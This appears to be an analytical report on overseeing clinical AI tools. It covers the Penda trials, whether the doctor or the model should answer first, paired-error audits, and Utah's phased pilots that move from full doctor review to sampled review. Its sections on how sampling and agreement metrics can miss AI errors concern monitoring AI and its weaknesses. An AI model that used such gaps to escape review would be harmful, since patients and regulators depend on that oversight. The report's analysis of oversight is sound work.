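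Coaching clinicians to resolve red alerts carries a risk, because some alerts are wrong. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours were informative, but the raters accepted more than half of the diagnoses still marked red. If a clinic ranks its staff by how many red alerts they leave unresolved, a clinician who is right to disagree with an alert has a reason to follow it anyway.

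The study has other limits. OpenAI funded it, and its employees took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote better notes could appear to have given better care. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer.

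In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues examined patients' outcomes more carefully. They followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The tool was randomly assigned to 52 of 103 clinical officers, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and the difference was not significant. Blinded reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better.

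Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm, so these results don't show that the tool is useless to patients. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the tool's effect between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 more, and the true range is probably wider because patients who saw the same clinician aren't independent. Many patients in primary care also recover even after a mistake.

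Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect. She thinks she would otherwise have sent the child home.

According to epocrates, reviewers considered more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts in the trial safe and appropriate, and they linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Clinicians still had to recognise the remaining alerts, fewer than 100, as unsuitable. The Penda studies are therefore good evidence that an LLM can catch clinicians' errors, but they provide much less evidence of how well clinicians catch an LLM's errors.

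### Whether the clinician or the model should answer first

At Penda, the clinician had usually formed an opinion before AI Consult responded. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse, in which the AI gives its opinion first. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise both.

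One group of 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group of 43 first answered using conventional resources, then gave the model the case and their answers, which they could revise afterwards.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

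The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, though the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Doctors who saw the model's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

This isn't a strong reason to show the model's answer first. The model scored higher than the unaided doctors, so doctors could improve their scores just by adopting its answers. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the results of Qazi and colleagues suggest that doctors might also adopt a wrong answer. Even in the doctor-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the model's second opinion, rose in 52 and stayed the same in 83.

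Letting the doctor answer first causes a different problem, because the model can copy the doctor. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the model answered first, but in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers. Those answers sometimes influenced the model even when it had explicit instructions to disregard them. A doctor who sees her own diagnosis repeated may mistake it for independent confirmation.

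A simple solution is to have the doctor and the model answer separately. The doctor records her judgement before seeing the model's, and the software withholds hers from the model until it has finished. In the trial, cases took about a minute longer on average when the doctor answered first, but the difference was not significant.

### How often both are wrong

Separate answers are useful only if the doctor and the model tend to make different mistakes. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed that each hospital test this on its own cases before adopting an LLM. In their paired-error audit, the hospital scores an unaided clinician and a fixed version of the model against a standard it has set in advance, then counts the cases in which both are right, only the clinician is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong.

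Their worked example has 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

$$0.095 \times 0.075 = 0.0071$$

of cases, or 0.71%, which is about 7 in 1,000. The audit finds 15, or 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. The ratio means that the model is more likely to fail when the clinician does. It is wrong in 16% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong, but in only 7% of those she gets right.

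A model with a ratio of 2.1 can still be useful as a check, since it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. The ratio also doesn't prove that the model has learned human mistakes. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The clinician is wrong in 50% of the hard cases and 5% of the others, and the model in 25% and about 5.6%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong in 1.5% of all cases, as in the example.

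Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from software engineering, where 27 separately developed versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict. In breast screening, too, AI has trouble with some of the same lesions as radiologists. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which LLMs' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other LLMs. A doctor is therefore probably a better check on an LLM than a second LLM is.

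When the clinician and the model are both wrong, the error is most dangerous if they give the same answer, because no disagreement warns the clinician. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite an estimate that such "false confirmation" affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the model are.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. With the error rates above, that limit is about 8.5 cases in 1,000, but the number found in an audit of that size could easily be higher or lower by chance. To be confident that the true rate is below the limit, the hospital would have to find no more than two shared errors. A pair with independent errors would average about seven, and would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of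 audits with 20,000.

Experts would need more than 3,300 hours to judge 20,000 cases at ten minutes each. Errors that cause serious harm are even harder to study, because a harm that occurs in 1% of cases would appear only about ten times in 1,000. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their cases, though this would make the results less specific to each hospital.

The limit of 1.2 also seems too strict, because hard cases alone can produce a ratio of 2.1. The counts in the table are probably more useful to a hospital. They show 80 errors that the model could help the clinician correct and 60 that it could lead her to make. The actual numbers depend on how she responds to the model's advice, so Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit in which clinicians use the model. As far as they know, nobody has yet published even the first kind of audit from a hospital that was adopting an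 LLM.

### Loss of skill

An audit also goes out of date if clinicians get worse at working unaided. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI.

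One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the AI to notice growths and searched less carefully without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and critics pointed out that the centres were also much busier afterwards. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed.

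Doctors who used the AI found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. If lost skill were the only cause, the loss would have had to outweigh all of the AI's help within three months, in doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Some of the fall therefore probably had another cause. The study is a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lose.

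At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but not in the other group. Clinicians may have learned from the tool to do their work better, or they may only have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. Rating their work with the tool switched off for a while would help distinguish the two.

### The reviewer's dilemma

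A reviewer who notices a possible error still has to decide whether to overrule the system. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump turns out to be cancer.

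A clinician can be at fault whether she follows the tool or overrides it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that refusing, without justification, a tool shown to reduce errors is a failure of professional responsibility. But the clinician is also responsible for recognising when the tool's output doesn't fit the patient, and her only way to check it may be to repeat the examination that led her to disagree.

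Unequal blame can make her follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Let $p$ be her estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, $B_o$ the blame for wrongly overruling it, and $B_f$ the blame for wrongly following it. She gets less blame on average by overruling it only if

$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}.$$

If wrongly following the system and wrongly overruling it would do the patient equal harm, a doctor should overrule it whenever she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. But if she would get four times as much blame for wrongly overruling it as for wrongly following it, she protects herself by following it unless she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. A doctor who expects more blame for trusting a machine may instead reject good advice.

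Hospitals can reduce this pressure by asking clinicians for a short reason both when they follow the system and when they overrule it, and by reviewing samples of both kinds of decision. When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues propose sending the case to a second clinician, who judges it independently. The first clinician then doesn't have to settle the disagreement alone, but a clinic with only one clinician on duty couldn't do this.

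## Utah's trials of prescribing by AI

In the experiments on clinicians, a person could still stop a wrong recommendation before it reached a patient. Utah is testing how much of that human checking can be removed. In January 2026 it became the first American state to let a company try renewing prescriptions by AI, and in October it approved a trial of new prescriptions by AI, for acne. In both trials doctors check every case at first, and will later check only a sample if the results are good enough.

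### A temporary waiver of the rules

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah, so a company whose software renewed prescriptions by itself would break the law. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange an exception for one company at a time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, promising not to enforce the rule against that company for up to 12 months, a period the state can extend. Utah calls this regulatory mitigation, and according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of mitigation is to gather evidence on whether the state should change the rule for everyone.

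The first agreement on prescribing is with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Doctronic signed it in October 2025 with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the Division won't act against the company for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also won't act against a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor's only part in a renewal is having their name on it. Other laws still apply, patients can still sue, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

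### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She creates a free account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the drug and the dose, and checks that the name on the label is hers. If the software can't do this, Doctronic turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support.

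Once the label passes, Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the chatbot asks how she takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about recent laboratory tests and checks her other medicines for interactions.

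The system compares all this with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4 a renewal. Another language model checks every conversation for mistakes, though the two models may well make some of the same ones.

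The system may not start a drug or change a dose. It also can't renew controlled substances such as opioids. This removes much of the early worry, reported in Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), that patients with addictions would manipulate it. Its list of about 190 drugs leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, even though the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and counts thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

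Ramipril is also on the list. In the NHS medication review, an LLM recommended stopping one of a patient's two ramipril tablets, which together made up her dose. Doctronic's system receives a photograph of one bottle, so it could misinterpret the same arrangement, but the Surescripts check would probably send her to a doctor.

### Three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' review in steps.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
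|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The system provides decision support in phase one. From phase two it would be autonomous, because a patient might have taken the pills for days before a doctor looked at her case.

Accounts of the trial differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to the whole trial or to each class of drug. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, while Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* gives 250 renewals per class. They differ because the state changed the rule. According to the Office's FAQ, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval.

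About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in phase one. Doctronic's system had therefore not yet renewed any prescriptions on its own. The 12-month term ended in late October 2026, and the Office had said that whether to continue was "a decision this office has to make". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* listed no extension by 4 November.

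### The medical board's objection

The doctors and physician assistants on Utah's licensing board learned of the trial only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

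The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board was worried about the later phases, when a doctor no longer approves every renewal, and for those the state could only promise more data. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

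Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the AI with. The board described how a doctor ought to handle a renewal, while the Office's May memorandum described how renewals often happen, with a covering doctor working through a queue of requests and giving each one limited attention. Utah's pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. The Office's comparison is better for deciding whether patients gain or lose, but the Office admitted that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review each request.

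The memorandum also dealt with the system's most serious gap, its lack of the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed. If a hospital doctor stopped the woman's lisinopril last week because her kidneys were failing, the prescription may still look active, and she may not think to mention it. A doctor with only the same information could make the same mistake, so the error would not be unique to AI. But her own doctor would probably have the hospital's letter.

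The Office decided not to require access to patients' records. By one estimate it cites, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of the people who stand to gain most. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to release their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both. The Office itself described the weakness of this compromise, which is that past test results matter most in long-term illness, the kind of illness the trial covers.

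The Office wanted firmer rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of a blood thinner such as apixaban, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools and other signs of bleeding, and a patient who answered "yes" to any of these would be sent to a doctor. Laboratory results would have to be on file, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The Office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, taken off the list, and the state has since removed it.

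### What the doctors' agreement shows

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

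| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The table is less favorable to the AI than the 91% figure. Doctors thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than the AI's approval (the 193 escalations they endorsed and the 65 renewals they questioned). The AI had escalated three quarters of these and would have renewed the rest. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the doctors in 742 cases, compared with 848 for Doctronic's system. The system is clearly better than such a program, but most of its agreement with the doctors is due to most renewals being routine.

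A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and agreed with the AI about two thirds of the time. The state also reports, as a result, that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is hard to interpret because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted. If two doctors each rejected 9% of cases at random, at least one of them would approve 99% of the time.

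*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports more usefully that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is about as much agreement as one can expect on questions where good doctors differ. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong, especially if they read the same incomplete notes, and the reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. If it never asked about black stools, or the patient forgot to mention them, the notes would look fine to every reviewer. To find out what the AI misses, a doctor would have to interview some of the patients again without seeing its notes.

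The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and clinicians tend to accept a machine's output too readily even when they have no stake in it. The state has begun an independent review. So far, the results show only that the AI's recommendation usually follows from its notes, not that the notes are complete or that patients did well on the renewed drugs.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. An outside adversarial test found potential weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience and help in several languages.

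Each overcautious escalation takes up a doctor's time on a $4 renewal, so reducing them will be tempting. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. As with the thresholds of the chest X-ray programs, removing some of the 87 needless escalations may also add to the 65 questionable renewals. The Office has said it isn't in a hurry.

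### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose doctors review $n$ renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5% when $p$ is above roughly $3/n$, so a rate higher than that is hard to believe.

| Cases with no serious error | Rate that is still plausible | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
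|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Even if doctors found no serious errors in phase one, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83 renewals, or about 1.2%. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in phase two would lower that limit to about 0.3% for those patients. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals, doctors would need to review about 30,000 without finding any. All of these numbers assume that the reviewers would notice every serious error.

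The change to 250 prescriptions per group matters because 250 cases spread over 190 drugs come to about one per drug, too few to reveal much about the dangerous ones. Counting by group is much better, though a group can still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and other strong blood thinners. If the trial's groups follow these classes, that class could advance mostly because of its aspirin renewals.

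Phase three has a different problem. Suppose the system makes ten serious errors in a month, and doctors review a random 10% of renewals. Each error has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that they see none of the ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The chance of missing every error is about 60% with a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, or with a 10% sample if the reviewer recognises only half of the errors she sees. A lasting fault will probably be found eventually. After three months, the chance that a 10% sample contains no errors is only about 4%, but by then 30 patients have received the wrong renewal.

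The agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but this won't help much, because the dangerous cases are the ones the system didn't escalate. It would be better to keep reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest, and to return to reviewing all cases for a while after each software change.

### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more trials. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults whose condition is stable, much as Doctronic does, and will also screen them for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose pelvic floor problems in women and draft exercise plans. Nolla Health will diagnose acne and prescribe for it. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

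Nolla's trial goes further than the renewals because the app has to diagnose the patient and choose the drug. When a patient asks for a renewal, a doctor has already done both. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app photographs the face from five angles, scores how severe the acne is and picks a treatment from a short list. The phone camera and bathroom lighting could affect the score, as surgeons' ink did with the skin classifiers, and a rash that looks like acne may be something else.

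Acne is a sensible condition to start with, because most mistakes will be mild and easy to reverse. The app may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Under rules that Utah calls hard stops, the app must also refuse or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a medical reason not to use the drugs.

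In the first stage of Nolla's trial, two doctors review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards in weekly checks. In the last, doctors review at least 10%. To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with the doctors and miss no hard stops. A severe adverse event sends the trial back to full review. Legion Health, which has a separate deal to renew some psychiatric drugs, must meet a stricter standard of agreement, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

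| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Psychiatric renewals | First prescriptions and renewals for acne |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
| Final stage | 5–10% sample | Sampling and audits after incidents | Sample of at least 10% |

Whether a system passes can depend on how agreement is counted. Doctronic would fail both of the other companies' tests with 91% agreement, but with 97%, the figure that includes second opinions, it would pass Nolla's and still fail Legion's. Nolla has two reviewers for every case, so the state will need a firm rule for cases in which only one of them agrees with the app. Luck can also affect the result, since a system that truly agrees with doctors 97% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring above 98% on Legion's first 250 cases.

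The condition about hard stops is informative only if enough patients trigger one. Suppose that 20 of Nolla's first 300 patients should be stopped, and the app stops all 20. By the same calculation as before, it could still miss up to 14% of such patients. Some hard stops also depend on what the patient says. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, a photograph of her face won't reveal it, and the reviewing doctors won't know that the app missed anything.

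### Whether software may prescribe

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law requires a pharmacist to have a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and Holland & Knight list this requirement among the limits that a state can't change. Utah therefore puts a licensed doctor's name on every AI prescription. The Office says that the doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". She plainly does so in phase one, but in the later phases she would approve a procedure and might never see the patient's case, so it is doubtful that she would be the prescriber in more than name.

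A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would remove the doubt. Introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, it would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe if state law authorises it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. A permanent Utah law could meet the first condition, but the companies would still need the FDA's permission. The bill doesn't settle who pays when the AI is wrong, and it lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

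The FDA's role is unsettled even without the bill. Software that diagnoses or treats people can be a medical device, as IDx-DR is. Federal law exempts some software that only advises a clinician, if the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. Doctronic has a stronger claim to this exemption while a doctor approves each renewal than it would in phase three. The Utah agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs, but leaves open whether those include FDA authorisation.

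Some people want to license AI systems the way states license doctors. In an article quoted by TechTarget, the physician Eric Bressman argues that medicine adopted common standards to protect patients from "uneven training and unproven practitioners", and that AI needs the same. In one of the models in Utah's slides, the FDA would evaluate a system's training. The system would then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision, somewhat like the current trials, and remain subject to discipline afterwards.

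The comparison with doctors has limits, though. Regulators who license doctors assume that someone who passes an examination also has the ordinary judgement it doesn't test, which LLMs can lack. A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little from month to month. The legal scholar Michelle Mello, who advises Utah on healthcare AI, has warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover one version of a system for one task, which would look more like authorising a device than licensing a doctor.

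### Who answers for harm

If the system renews a blood thinner for a man who has started to bleed, and he has a stroke, he can sue Doctronic, because the agreement waives none of his legal remedies. Until recently he might have had trouble collecting. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have been $200 unless he had more than 50 renewals in six months. In May the Office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. The Office now says that companies in the trials may not broadly disclaim liability, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions or insure themselves, though self-insurance protects patients only as long as the company has the money to pay claims.

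He could also sue the doctor whose name is on the prescription. The Office calls her the "accountable practitioner" and says the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the Division promises not to discipline her merely for being the named prescriber. The waiver makes sense from her side, because in phase three she would be answerable for thousands of renewals she had never seen. But it also means a doctor has less to fear from the licensing authority if she lends her name to a carelessly run system.

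The clinic that first prescribed the drug would probably not be responsible, since it had no part in the renewal. The agreement's workflow has no step for telling the clinic about the renewal. Utah chooses which risks patients may run, but Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the Office and the Division that arise from its work in the trial.

Supporters consider this clarity one of the scheme's strengths. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the agreement defines responsibility in advance, so that clinicians can take part without risking their licences. Mello, however, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Her criticism predates the Office's demands in May, which partly address it. Nobody has defined when a mistake by the AI counts as negligent. According to Holland & Knight,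 the agreements don't alter the professional standard of care, which suggests that a court would ask what a competent doctor would have done.

Non-human errors would tend to fail that test, since a competent doctor by definition wouldn't make them. A doctor with an excellent record still has to compensate a patient she harms through negligence, and it is difficult to see why a company should be treated more leniently because its system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do overall.

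It could be hard to prove that the AI made a mistake. Doctronic has to log every step of the AI's decision, but the agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The man with the stroke might need a lawsuit to find out what the system asked him. It would be simpler if the company accepted liability by contract for every renewal that no doctor had reviewed, as the maker of IDx-DR does for that system's diagnoses.

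### What patients must be told

Before the chatbot handles a renewal request, Doctronic must tell the patient its name and contact details, that she is talking to generative AI, exactly how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must confirm that she has received this information and consent to taking part. The option of a human review must stay visible throughout.

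The required disclosures include the company's contact details but leave out some facts that a patient would probably want more. She should know whether a doctor will check her renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, since this changes from one phase to the next. She should also know that the system can't access her medical record unless she releases it. Otherwise, she may assume it already has the record and not mention a recent hospital stay.

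Doctronic is not allowed to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Mondaq reports that the company has publicly said it won't train future models on patient data, but its proposal to the state includes using clinical outcomes to train the AI. These could both be true if the outcomes are only summary figures, but patients should be told whether they are.

Consent also means less when the alternative is to go without the drug. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and the wait for a first appointment can be weeks or months. A patient with three pills left may agree to anything to get a refill. The free video visit that the Office proposed in May would help her more than a longer consent form, if a doctor is available before the pills run out.
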